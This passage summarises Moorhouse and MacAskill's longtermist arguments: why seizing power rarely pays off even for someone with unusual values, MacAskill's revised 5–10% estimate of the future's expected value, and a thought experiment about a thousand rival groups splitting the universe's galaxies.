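Moorhouse and MacAskill think that seizing power is usually a bad plan, even for someone who expects little agreement. In their example, a person starts with a billionth of all power and increases her share a hundredfold over her lifetime. The future would still be only about a millionth as good, by her standards, as if she controlled everything. They think she could probably do more by assuming that people's values would broadly converge, and helping humanity to survive and choose well.

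In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He moved closer to 10% after considering the arguments about trade and convergence, and settled on 5–10% after further analysis. This is a personal best guess, and he warns that his optimism about trade mostly leaves aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Because the figure is an average, it could reflect a small chance of a nearly ideal future and a large chance of a nearly worthless one.

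Even if the figure were low, people might still use every galaxy. Suppose a thousand groups with rival linear values divide the universe equally, and each thinks that what the others do is worthless. Each group would have 20 million galaxies, and by its standards the future would achieve a thousandth of its potential, even though every galaxy was in use. So people could remake most of the universe without agreeing on what it was for. Equally, everyone might converge on taking no more than they need, and leave nearly all of it alone.
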